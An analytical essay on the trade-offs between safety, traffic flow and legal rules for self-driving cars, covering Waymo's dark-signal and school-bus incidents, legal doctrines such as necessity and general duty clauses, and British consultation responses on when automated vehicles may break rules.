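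Suppose the light turns yellow when the self-driving car is 38 metres from the line. If it carries on at 50 km/h, it reaches the line in 2.7 seconds. With a three-second yellow, it enters just before the light turns red and is still in the junction afterwards, so it risks colliding with a driver from the side road or a pedestrian who sets off early. If it stops, it risks a rear-end crash that could injure its passengers and the driver behind.

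The yellow light's purpose is presumably to empty the junction before crossing traffic starts to move. Stopping and getting through in time both serve this purpose, so it does not determine which the car should do. A developer has to compare the chance and severity of a rear-end collision with those of a crash in the junction. She can estimate the chances from measurements, but counting a collision with a pedestrian as ten times as bad as a rear-end collision is a value judgement.

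Physics does rule out some answers. In three seconds the car covers about 42 metres, so if it never braked harder than 3 m/s² and was 44 metres away when the light changed, it could neither stop before the line nor reach it before red. Raising the braking limit to 3.5 m/s² removes this problem, but any single limit is crude because a self-driving car can see what is behind it. It can brake hard without risking a rear-end crash if the road behind is empty, but it might do better to continue if a lorry is close behind. Engineers can turn "reasonably possible" into thresholds that depend on such facts, but someone still has to choose the weights used to set them.

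### Caution and flow

In 2015, police in California stopped a Google car for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, an example of the same trade-off over a whole trip.

Google's speed cap had a safety benefit. With a one-second reaction and hard braking, a car needs about 20 metres to stop from 24 mph and about 36 metres from 35 mph. At the lower speed it also has less than half the kinetic energy, so any collision is milder. But driving at 24 mph instead of 35 adds about 47 seconds to each mile. If ten drivers are stuck behind, they lose nearly eight minutes in total over that mile, and some may overtake dangerously.

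California's rule against blocking traffic protects the "normal and reasonable" movement of traffic, but it does not state how much delay an extra metre of stopping distance justifies. Measuring speeds can show what is normal, but deciding what is reasonable is partly a value judgement.

The exception for speeds "necessary for safe operation" can also be read in two ways. A narrow reading would count only dangers on the road, such as ice or fog. A broad reading would also count the limits of the vehicle, so it would cover Google's car if its software could not react safely at 35 mph, even though the cars behind it could safely go faster. The text gives the broad reading some support, because it allows slow driving because of a gradient, which benefits heavy lorries that cannot climb any faster. But the broad reading would also allow a company to release software of any quality and hold other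 traffic to whatever speed that software could handle.

Prakken raises a similar problem about stop signs that are missing from a car's map. Google said that its cars recognised almost all such signs and would stay safe if they missed one, because they always watch for traffic, pedestrians and obstacles. Prakken accepts that this may keep people safe but adds that a car in doubt may drive very slowly, which serves only one of the two purposes of traffic law.

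Other considerations matter besides safety and speed. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) sorts the reasons that experts gave for how automated vehicles should behave. Some experts regarded compliance with traffic rules as a moral baseline. Others wanted courteous, non-threatening driving that earns trust, or smooth driving that saves fuel. A car that lets every waiting driver out of a side road is courteous, but it makes the traffic behind it stop and start. The answers show which reasons experts think are relevant, but not how much weight each should have.

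### What road users tell each other by moving

Drivers also rely on conventions that no traffic code contains. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, called this a "driving culture". They criticised designers for considering safety and efficiency but neglecting how the human drivers around a robotic car behave. They extracted typical values from a large database of everyday driving. Developers can use such values to infer what other drivers probably expect, though a common habit can still be bad.

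Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied the conventions more closely by watching what happened when self-driving cars got them wrong. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, examining individual sequences in depth (University of Copenhagen, 2023). In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) explains that road users combine elements of movement to make and accept offers, make requests, and show urgency or preferences.

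*Inside Autonomous Vehicles* describes one of the videos, in which a family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, at a place with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. A passenger opens the window and shouts an apology for the "self-driving car".

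When the car slowed down, it in effect signalled that the family could cross, and the parents waved to decline. The car then repeated the signal by stopping, but moved once they had accepted. The stop misled the family and made the street more dangerous than if the car had driven past, even though stopping for pedestrians looks cautious and it is hard to find a specific traffic rule that the car broke before the last moment. A general duty clause would probably cover the final movement, but it would not help a developer much with the 11 seconds before it.

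In The Conversation, Brown describes a wider tendency of self-driving cars to stop in the middle of the road at a perceived problem, which can cause bigger ones. The videos are good evidence that this happens and of how it happens, but we can't reliably estimate its frequency from them, because people tend to upload funny or alarming incidents and the software has changed since 2023.

### Four kinds of failure

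When a self-driving car does something wrong, the fault may lie in how it perceives, how it classifies what it perceives, the rules it contains, or how it weighs those rules. A stopped school bus is a convenient example because nearly every US road user knows that drivers must stop for one while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out.

| Failure | What goes wrong at the bus | Likely remedy |
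|---|---|---|
| To perceive | The system does not detect the bus or its stop arm | Better sensors or detection software |
| To classify | It detects a bus but treats it as an ordinary parked one | More training examples, or better labels |
| To know the rule | It recognises a school bus with active signals, but its software contains no duty to stop | A correction to the legal content |
| To judge | It has the facts and the rule right, but gives more weight to something else and drives on | Different priorities or weights |

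In all four cases, someone on the pavement sees only a car driving past a bus. Telling the cases apart usually requires the company's internal records. This matters because a fix for one failure may not help with the others. For example, a sharper camera would not help a car that had already detected the bus.

A recall in May 2026 shows how narrow the difference can be between misclassifying a hazard and misjudging its risk. The robotaxi company Waymo reported a fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. Perception had worked, since the car had detected the water. Whether the car then failed to classify the depth or to judge the risk depends on what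 the software had computed about the water.

Regulators also apply standards that require judgement to self-driving vehicles. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether it had "exercised appropriate caution". The posted speed limit is only part of that inquiry, because a car could comply with it and still be going too fast for a street full of small children at the start of the school day.

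### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars got stuck at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A man told Fortune (2025) that he had counted five of them crowding the junction outside his flat, where his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

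Waymo's cars were already programmed with the rule for dark signals. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company explains that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car sent a request for confirmation to a human agent before it went. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

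Waymo does not disclose what the cars' queries were. The uncertainty was about how to classify the scene if the query was whether the signal was really dark, or about whether to go if it was whether the way was clear. Either way, the cars waited for an answer because of a judgement Waymo had made years earlier. The company says it introduced these checks out of caution in its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

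The judgement was reasonable for a single dark signal, when an agent can answer in seconds. Waiting causes far more disruption when many cars ask at once. Suppose, for illustration, that agents can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after an hour 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach an agent. A car that waits as a precaution then blocks a junction for 12 minutes.

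Much of the disruption fell on other people. In messages quoted in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor told Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, reports figures from later public hearings that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day and that people had to move about 60 cars by hand. These figures are second-hand, and we can't compare them directly with the 7,000 crossings because some of the stops may have happened elsewhere or ended in a successful crossing. They do suggest that the delays were more than a few isolated cases.

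Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote agents treat each car as independent. Twenty cars waiting at junctions can block traffic across a district, even though it may be prudent for a single car to wait.

Waymo, defending itself, attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals. That may be true of the traffic as a whole, but it does not explain why cars programmed with the rule stood still. Waymo's announced remedy is more informative, because it leaves the rule unchanged and gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". With that information, a car can identify a dark signal with more certainty and has less need to request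 confirmation.

### Stopped school buses

The rule in the school-bus cases is much more precise. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that all 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Texas also requires them to remain stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side.

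NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's cars had built-in features to keep them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this method, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way.

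The software misread the situation, because a bus letting children on and off is normally not trying to move. It also made an error of judgement by giving clearing the way priority over staying put. Waymo describes a fix only for the second error. The new software no longer puts moving out of the way above remaining stationary for a bus with active signals. This seems the right place for the fix, because with the correct priorities the car stays where it is even if it misreads the bus.

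The mistake resembles a poor attempt to interpret a rule by its purpose. Keeping traffic moving is a purpose of traffic law, and it was the main reason to cross the line with the broken-down van. But the school-bus rule exists to hold traffic back while children cross. The rule is meant to obstruct traffic, so the obstruction cannot be a reason to disregard it.

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November, but the violations continued. The company attributed 12 citations to the fault. According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025), the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November. Incidents without a citation may explain some of the difference, but other causes could also contribute. CBS News reported a 20th incident in Austin by 1 December.

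An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs it from video. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. An agent in Michigan replied "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the car then drove past.

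Here a person misclassified the scene. The car had stopped correctly and asked about the fact on which its legal duty depended, but it would have done better not to ask. The design was also questionable, because it let one mistaken answer release the car from a stop while the car's own sensors were presumably still detecting the bus. Since a wrong "no" could injure a child and a wrong "yes" would delay the car by perhaps a minute, a developer could reasonably demand much stronger evidence for going than for staying.

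Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to self-driving vehicles. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer claims that its cars perform better around school buses than people do. He may be right, but the total number of human violations can't show this, because there are far more human drivers. A fair comparison would use the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both groups.

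Investigators have not settled whether the repair worked. Audacy reports that the NTSB added an incident of 25 March 2026 to its inquiry. NHTSA then opened a review of the recall that covers 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA aims to "identify the causes" of the later reports, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Until it does, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the reported incidents were failures of judgement and how many came from misclassification by software or people.

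### The objection that traffic law is precise

Someone could accept all of these cases and still object that they give judgement too large a role. Prakken best supports this objection. He describes the world of traffic as relatively simple, closed and predictable, and the Dutch rules as rather precise and concrete. He counts only three genuinely open norms in Dutch traffic law: the general duty clause, a rule on causing death or serious injury by one's fault, and the liability rule that protects cyclists and pedestrians. The detailed regulations make much of the general duty clause precise by listing what counts as dangerous. He also expects most situations that a self-driving car meets to be legally standard.

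This is convincing as a claim about legal disputes. Lawyers would have nothing to argue about in most of a car's trip, and nobody disputes that Waymo's cars should have waited for the buses. Precise rules make violations easy to identify, which is why a school district with cameras on its buses could document so many.

A situation can be legally standard and still require a value judgement. The law permits a wide range of positions in the lane, speeds below the limit and distances from the car in front, and the car has to choose one of each. Lawmakers could remove some of this freedom, for instance by requiring drivers to stop at a yellow light whenever braking at 4 m/s² would be enough. Lawmakers would then have to make the judgement about rear-end crashes themselves, which might be an improvement, since they answer to voters.

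A fleet can often meet situations that are rare for any one driver. According to NHTSA, Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, they would meet a once-in-a-million-miles situation about twice a week. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would take a century to cover a million miles.

Precision also depends on more than each rule's wording. The school-bus rule was about as clear as a traffic rule can be, but the cars broke it because their software let another aim override it. Similarly, if Prakken is right that the general duty clause in Dutch law can override any specific rule, then even the most exact rule in the traffic code has an exception written in some of the code's vaguest language.

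## How the law lets safety override a rule's wording

A British driver who crosses a solid white line to pass a broken-down van commits no offence, because the rule has an exception for stationary vehicles. A driver who does 33 mph in a 30 mph zone does commit an offence. The police will probably ignore it, but if each driver then hits a cyclist, the speeding driver goes to court having already broken the law.

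The legal mechanism that lets a driver off therefore matters. Mechanisms differ in who decides that safety overrides the rule, whether that decision comes before or after the event, and to what extent the driver is still in breach.

| Device | How it works | The driver's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Written exception | The code lists cases that the rule does not cover | No breach, if the driver meets the conditions |
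| Priority between rules | The code, or a general legal principle, ranks two conflicting rules | No breach of the lower rule, and a duty to follow the higher one |
| General duty clause | A ban on causing danger overrides a specific rule that would cause it | No breach of the specific rule, and obeying it may be an offence |
| Purposive reading | A court decides that the rule was never meant for this case | No breach, but the driver finds out only afterwards |
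| Necessity | A criminal court accepts that the driver broke the rule to prevent a greater harm | Acquittal |
| Excused breach | A civil court accepts that the driver had a good reason for the breach | The breach does not count as negligence, but a fine remains possible |
| Non-enforcement | Police or prosecutors take no action | An offence without a penalty, which may still count in a civil claim |

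The same facts can support a necessity defense in criminal court, which decides whether to convict the driver, and an excused breach in civil court, which decides who pays for the injuries.

### Exceptions and priorities

Rule 129 of *The Highway Code*, reproduced in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, shows how detailed a written exception can be. Besides passing stationary vehicles, a driver may cross a solid line on her side, when it is safe, to reach a side road or adjoining premises. If necessary, and provided the road is clear, she may also cross it to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. The exception doesn't cover a cyclist riding at 12 mph, so the driver behind has to wait even if the road is clear.

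The legal exceptions have been wider than that summary. *Double white lines*, from the trade magazine Commercial Motor, covers the British regulations as they stood in 1968 and also lists exceptions for avoiding an accident and for circumstances outside the driver's control. The Hong Kong Transport Department allows drivers to cross double white lines to avoid an accident or to follow a police officer's direction. Without a written exception, a driver who broke the rule to avoid an accident would have to argue in court that doing so was justified.

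Priorities determine which rule prevails when two conflict. The traffic code sets some of them. In the Netherlands, for example, traffic lights prevail over signs about who gives way. Where the code doesn't rank the rules, Prakken relies on two old legal principles. Under *lex specialis*, the more specific rule prevails. Dutch drivers must give way to traffic from the right, but a driver on an unpaved road must give way to drivers on a paved one, and everyone must give way to trams. A driver on a paved road can therefore go ahead of a car coming out of an unpaved farm track on her right. Under *lex superior*, a rule in a statute prevails over one in a lower regulation.

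Exceptions and priorities have the great advantage that drivers can know about them before setting off, but they only resolve conflicts that somebody foresaw.

### The general duty clause

Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act bans causing danger or impeding traffic, and it covers conflicts that nobody foresaw. It prevails over the detailed traffic rules under *lex superior* because the Act is a statute and those rules are in a lower regulation.

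Suppose a lorry skids into a driver's lane and she can escape only by crossing a solid line into an empty lane. If she stays where she is, she obeys the line but helps to cause a collision. Article 5 permits her to cross, and arguably forbids her to stay.

Article 5 overrides a specific rule only if the driver cannot comply with both. Google's slow car could have obeyed both Article 5 and the 35 mph limit by driving at 33 mph, so, as Prakken points out, Article 5 would not create an exception to the limit. Because a limit is not a permission, a driver who crashes in fog at the posted speed can't defend herself by citing the limit.

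Priority at a junction is also conditional. According to *The Official Highway Code*, the British rules never give drivers the right of way. They advise drivers when to give way, and drivers should always give way if it can help to avoid an incident.

The German road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, make this principle binding. Section 11(3) requires drivers to give up priority, or any other right to proceed, when the traffic situation makes it necessary. Other drivers may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with the driver who is giving way. The provision can only require more caution, so it can oblige a driver to wait at a green light but does not allow her to drive through a red one.

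Section 1 of the same regulations, the German general duty clause, requires constant care and mutual consideration. It forbids road users to harm or endanger others, or to obstruct or inconvenience them more than is unavoidable in the circumstances.

The Dutch clause lacks that qualification about unavoidable obstruction. Prakken says that Article 5 creates exceptions for impediment as well as for danger. Taken literally, this would defeat much of the traffic code, since every red light impedes someone. He cites no judgment in which a Dutch court excused a driver merely because a rule was holding up traffic, and his account of the courts suggests that such judgments would be rare. He writes that liability for traffic offences depends very largely on whether the driver violated a rule and, in some cases, whether harm followed. Courts seldom accept a plea of exceptional circumstances. The clause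 is therefore a much safer basis for overriding a rule to avoid danger than to avoid delay.

### The wrong side of Sunrise Highway

New York's traffic law had no clause like Article 5, so in *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939) the state's Court of Appeals had to find the exception in the rule's purpose.

Anna Tedla and her brother, John Bachek, collected junk for a living. At about six o'clock on a Sunday evening in December, they were walking east along Sunrise Highway, pushing baby carriages full of junk and wood. It was dark, and there was evidence that Bachek, who was deaf and mute, was carrying a lighted lantern. The highway had two roadways separated by a strip of soft grass, and no footpaths. A car struck them from behind, injuring Tedla and killing Bachek.

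A 1933 statute required pedestrians on a roadway to keep left of the centre line, where they would face traffic. Tedla and Bachek were on the right. But a state policeman testified that very few cars were going east, while Sunday-night traffic was very heavy on the westbound roadway, where the statute would have put them.

The jury blamed the motorist alone. On appeal, the defendants did not dispute his negligence but argued that breaking the statute made the pedestrians negligent as a matter of law, which at that time would have barred any compensation. They relied on *Martin v. Herzog*, in which the same court had held that driving a vehicle at night without the lights required by statute was "negligence in itself".

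Judge Lehman distinguished two kinds of statute. Some prescribe a safeguard against a known danger, such as lights on a vehicle. Obeying them can't add to the danger, so a court has no reason to allow exceptions. Others are rules of the road, which tell people how to proceed so that they can anticipate each other in ordinary conditions. In unusual conditions, strictly obeying such a rule can cause the accident it exists to prevent. The legislature presumably required pedestrians to walk on the left so that they could see approaching cars and look after themselves. Lehman thought it unreasonable to suppose that the legislature meant them to stay on the left when doing so would put them in more danger.

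The court upheld the awards, but two judges dissented, relying on *Martin v. Herzog*. Under the ruling, a pedestrian who ignores the rule without good reason is still at fault, and the legislature can exclude such exceptions by clear language. Because the case was about compensation, the court did not have to decide whether Tedla could have been fined.

Lehman's distinction works better for some rules than for others. The duty to stop for a school bus resembles a safeguard, because stopping hardly ever endangers anyone. A solid line is clearly a rule of the road. A red light has features of both, since stopping at one is nearly always safe but may not be when a lorry with failing brakes is close behind. If a court classed the red light as a safeguard, it would rule out an exception before considering the danger from the lorry.

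Lehman found support in the first *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers. A comment on its section 286 says that some traffic laws seem to apply in every situation but, given their purpose, cover only ordinary ones. For instance, a law that requires everyone to drive on the right may allow a driver to use the left if this is likely to prevent accidents rather than cause them.

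Section 288A of the second *Restatement*, published in 1965, lists excuses that stop a breach from counting as negligence. They include an emergency that the driver did not create and a case in which compliance would have involved a greater risk of harm. Under the earlier comment's reasoning, the statute did not cover Tedla's walk, whereas under the later approach she broke it with a good excuse. She would receive compensation either way, but only the earlier reasoning would obviously help her against a fine.

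### Fire engines at red lights

English law once had no exception for a fire engine at a red light. According to *Buckoke v Greater London Council* (1971), a case summary, the council's Brigade Order 144/8 nevertheless told drivers on their way to an emergency to stop at the light, check the traffic, and go through only when it was safe, using lights and sirens to warn others. Firefighters and their union challenged the order, arguing that it encouraged drivers to break the law.

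In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning imagined a fire engine with ladders approaching a light as it turns red. The road is clear in all directions. A man is at the upstairs window of a burning house 200 yards ahead, and he will die if the driver waits 60 seconds for green. Denning suggested to the lawyers on both sides that the driver might have a defence of necessity, but both denied it, and he accepted that they were right. The driver would still be guilty, though the emergency could reduce the penalty. He added that nobody should prosecute such a driver, who deserved congratulations.

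The court upheld the order, since the law does not require a prosecution for every offence. Fire crews therefore had to rely on the law not being enforced. A judge's remark that nobody should prosecute them does not rule out a prosecution, and it does not protect them from a claim for damages if the fire engine hits someone on the way.

The court recommended legislation. Five months later, the MP Clinton Davis complained in the Commons that emergency drivers still ran a legal risk at every red light (Hansard, *HC Deb 22 July 1971 vol 821 cc1661-2*, 1971). The minister replied that the court had also made clear that opinion was divided, and that he had to consult before changing the law.

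The traffic sign regulations later gained a written exception to the red-light rule. The Court of Appeal set out the 2002 version in *Craggy v Chief Constable of Cleveland Police* (2009). If stopping would be likely to hinder a vehicle in use for fire, ambulance or police purposes, its driver could treat the red light as a give-way sign. The driver could not cross in a way that was likely to endanger anyone, or that would make a driver with a green light change speed or course to avoid an accident.

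The exception was better for emergency drivers than Denning's congratulations, because a driver who met its conditions committed no offence. But in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Harris* (1994), the court held that because the regulation already specified the care an emergency driver must take when crossing on red, a driver who failed to meet its conditions could not rely on the defence of necessity instead.

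*Craggy* shows how demanding those conditions were. Before dawn in Middlesbrough, a police car and a fire engine were answering separate emergency calls. The police car entered a junction on green at about 50 mph as the fire engine entered on red at about 15 mph. Buildings blocked the view between them, each driver's siren drowned out the other's, and they collided. The fire engine's driver sued, but his own lawyer accepted that he had been partly at fault, because he did not qualify for the exception.

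An exemption from one traffic rule does not remove a driver's other duties. The Court of Appeal held that the police driver, though exempt from the 30 mph limit, still had the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. He had met that duty because his lights and siren were on and he could not reasonably have foreseen a second emergency vehicle crossing against the light.

### Necessity

For drivers without a written exception, English courts do now recognise a defence of necessity, which they also call duress of circumstances. They define it narrowly. High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Mullally* (2006) sets out the test, which the prosecution has to disprove once the driver has raised the defence:

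- The driver must have acted because she genuinely believed that otherwise she, or someone she could reasonably regard herself as responsible for, would die or suffer serious injury.
- A sober person of reasonable firmness with her characteristics might have done the same.
- The threat must have been present when she committed the offence, and she must have had no other way out that a reasonable person would have taken.

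Anne Mullally had gone to protect her sister from the sister's violent partner. He assaulted her and threatened to throw her down an iron stairway. She called the police, then drove off with her daughter, although she was over the alcohol limit. As they passed the sister's address, the daughter told her that the police had arrived, but Mullally drove on for about half a mile. The magistrates acquitted her, but the High Court told them to convict because, once she knew the police were there, a reasonable person would have relied on them for protection. The court did not criticise the magistrates' view of her initial escape.

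The defence of necessity therefore ends when the danger ends. In an earlier case discussed in *Crown Prosecution Service v Brown*, a man drove away from an attack in a pub car park and continued for at least a mile and a half to his home. The judge could see how the defence covered part of that journey.

Breaking the rule must also be capable of preventing the harm. In LCCSA's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Hicks* (2002), a father drove while over the alcohol limit to buy medicine for his sick daughter. The court held that either she was not in serious danger or, if she was, the medicine would not have removed the danger.

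The High Court was more generous to James Pipe, whom a police officer recorded at 106 mph on the A12 in Essex. According to *Phil Williams defends acquitted mercy dash motorist* (2012), published by No5, his barrister's chambers, Pipe was taking his girlfriend's 14-year-old nephew to hospital. The boy had badly damaged his ligaments in a football match and was screaming in pain, and they had waited more than half an hour for an ambulance. The magistrates convicted Pipe because the injury did not threaten the boy's life. The High Court ruled that this was the wrong test and quashed the conviction.

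According to LCCSA's *James Pipe v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), the ruling was that the magistrates might have reached a different result under the right test. The judge did not go as far as holding that driving at 106 mph was necessary. The boy was already injured, and it's unclear what further harm a journey at 70 mph would have caused.

A driver without a defence may still ask for a lighter penalty by showing "special reasons" under English law. The conviction stands, but the court can decide not to disqualify her or mark her licence. Courts are strict about this too. In *Davies v Crown Prosecution Service (Bradford)*, a diabetic driver who felt an attack coming on sped up so he could pull over and take glucose. He pleaded guilty to speeding, and the court refused to find special reasons, though it might have wished to be sympathetic.

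Police tolerance gives a driver less protection than any of these. *My Car Broke the Law*, a post in the Michigan Technology Law Review, cites a British police guideline that sets the threshold for enforcement at 10 per cent plus 2 mph over the limit, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. According to the post, a US court would probably treat exceeding the limit by even 1 mph as negligence in itself. A driver who relies on tolerance avoids the fine but can still be held liable if she hits someone.

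### Three drivers at a red light

Suppose a driver is first at a red light and an ambulance comes up behind her with its siren on. She could let it through by moving two metres past the stop line. The British exception, in its 2002 wording, covered the ambulance but not her car. The defence of necessity also fits her case badly, because she does not know how ill the patient is and is not responsible for a stranger.

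She could argue that the light is there to separate streams of traffic, and that moving two metres onto empty tarmac does not interfere with this. That is a reasonable purposive argument, but she would be making it after the event. In Honest John's *Come on you reds* (2009), a motoring column, a reader mentions a newspaper report that a man in Manchester was fined for crossing the line by a yard to let a police vehicle pass. The account is third-hand, so it shows only that the risk of a fine is plausible. In the Netherlands she could add that she would otherwise be impeding the ambulance, although Article 5 would count against her if moving forward put her in the path of crossing traffic.

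If she is instead carrying a bleeding passenger to hospital, her case for necessity is much stronger. She is responsible for the passenger, and under *Pipe* the wound need not be life-threatening. She still has to show that waiting for an ambulance was not a reasonable alternative and that going through the light could make a difference. A 60-second wait adds only 5 per cent to a 20-minute journey, though several red lights add up. A prosecutor might cite *Harris* and argue that the regulations already settle who may pass a red light. That argument seems weak against a private driver, because the court in *Harris* relied on the fact that the regulation specified the care an emergency driver must take. The regulation specified nothing for her.

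A New York court could treat the same emergency as an excuse in a civil claim. The Dutch general duty clause is less clearly useful, because it concerns danger on the road and her passenger's danger is medical.

A driver whom a police officer waves through a red light is in the strongest legal position. Under the Vienna convention and the Dutch code, the officer's instruction outranks the signal, so she has a duty to go and needs no defence. English case law is similar but conditional. *Johnson v Phillips* (1975) held that a constable may direct motorists to disobey traffic regulations if this is necessary to protect life or property. *Obey or not obey question* adds that people need not obey directions that an officer gives arbitrarily or from personal motives. A driver can rarely judge an officer's reasons from behind the wheel, so in practice she has to assume they are good. She also has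 to keep looking, because the officer may not have seen a motorcyclist coming from the left.

### Danger and delay

None of these devices clearly helps the driver behind the broken-down van if the code lacks Britain's exception for stationary vehicles. No officer is present, and no higher rule requires her to pass. Nobody is hurt, so she can't plead necessity. The comment in the first *Restatement* allows driving on the wrong side when this is likely to prevent accidents. Moving into the empty oncoming lane would probably not cause an accident, but it would not prevent one either. She could argue from the Dutch ban on impeding traffic, but that is the weaker half of Article 5, and her best hope is that the police would ignore the breach.

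Her position would be considerably stronger if the van had stopped just beyond a blind bend, because the queue behind it might reach back to where an approaching lorry driver couldn't see it in time to brake. Waiting would then expose specific people to the risk of a specific collision, and crossing the line would shorten the queue. A Dutch court could apply the ban on causing danger, and an American court could find that obeying the rule was riskier than breaking it. She would still have to show that she could see far enough ahead to cross safely and that warning the traffic behind would not have been enough.

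## Should a self-driving vehicle be allowed to break a traffic rule for safety?

A human driver who breaks a rule to prevent a crash decides in a second or two and explains herself afterwards, whereas the developer of a self-driving car has to decide in advance, possibly years before the car meets the situation. Suppose a child runs out in front of the car, too close for it to stop, and the pavement beside it looks empty. English law forbids driving on the pavement, and the developer has to decide whether the software may swerve onto it anyway.

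*Automated Vehicles* (2018), a consultation paper from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, considers a driver who could swerve onto the pavement to avoid a child. It is fairly clear that a human driver should put avoiding the child first. No prosecutor would charge her with driving on the pavement, and failing to swerve might even count as careless or dangerous driving. Yet some developers argued that a self-driving car should never swerve if this means breaking a rule, because braking is enough to meet its duty. One person compared the car to a tram, which nobody expects to leave its rails to avoid someone on the track.

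Those who would keep self-driving cars off the pavement want pedestrians to know where a car will go as surely as they know where a tram will go. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a tram, unlike a car, cannot steer.

### Three test cases

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked in a consultation whether a self-driving vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within the margin that police tolerate, or edge through pedestrians who block its way. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2019) analyses the 178 responses.

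| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 70 of 124 said yes (56%) |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 64 of 124 said yes (52%) |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing? | 46 of 124 said yes (37%) |
| Exceed the speed limit within police tolerances? | About half of 123 said never, and about half said sometimes |
| Edge through pedestrians, at some risk of injury? | About 60 of 125 were strongly against, and about 30 argued for it in some circumstances |

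The respondents chose to take part, and many were companies, insurers or campaign groups, so the figures do not measure public opinion. The percentages for the pavement count only respondents who explicitly said yes, and some of the others gave no clear answer.

British law is inconsistent about driving on the pavement. A statute of 1835 bans driving on footpaths in England without any explicit exception, while the Road Traffic Act 1988 excuses a driver who did so to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. Supporters of an exception for self-driving cars mostly argued that the cars should have the same options as human drivers. Opponents pointed out that hitting a kerb can burst a tyre, that the sensors may not detect someone coming out of a garden, and that pedestrians have nothing to protect them. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, expected that swerving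 would extremely rarely be the best action on roads with a 30 mph limit.

The two sides were closer than their slogans suggest, because much of the disagreement was about speed. Someone can consistently allow a car to creep onto an empty kerb for an ambulance but forbid it to swerve there at 30 mph. Brake, a road safety charity, answered "Never" to sudden manoeuvres onto the pavement, but accepted that a car could mount it slowly for an emergency vehicle if its developer had shown that this was safe. A bus operators' association suggested a maximum of about 5 km/h. IAM RoadSmart's *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019) would allow the manoeuvre only with a full safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe.

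The motoring organisation RAC polled 2,201 motorists on whether automated vehicles should be allowed to exceed the speed limit within police tolerances. Support was 68 per cent if this kept traffic flowing, 75 per cent if it avoided sharp braking at the start of a lower limit, and 85 per cent if it was in the interests of safety, such as overtaking quickly to avoid a collision. The RAC did not poll pedestrians, and in its last question it assumed that speeding would make the manoeuvre safer.

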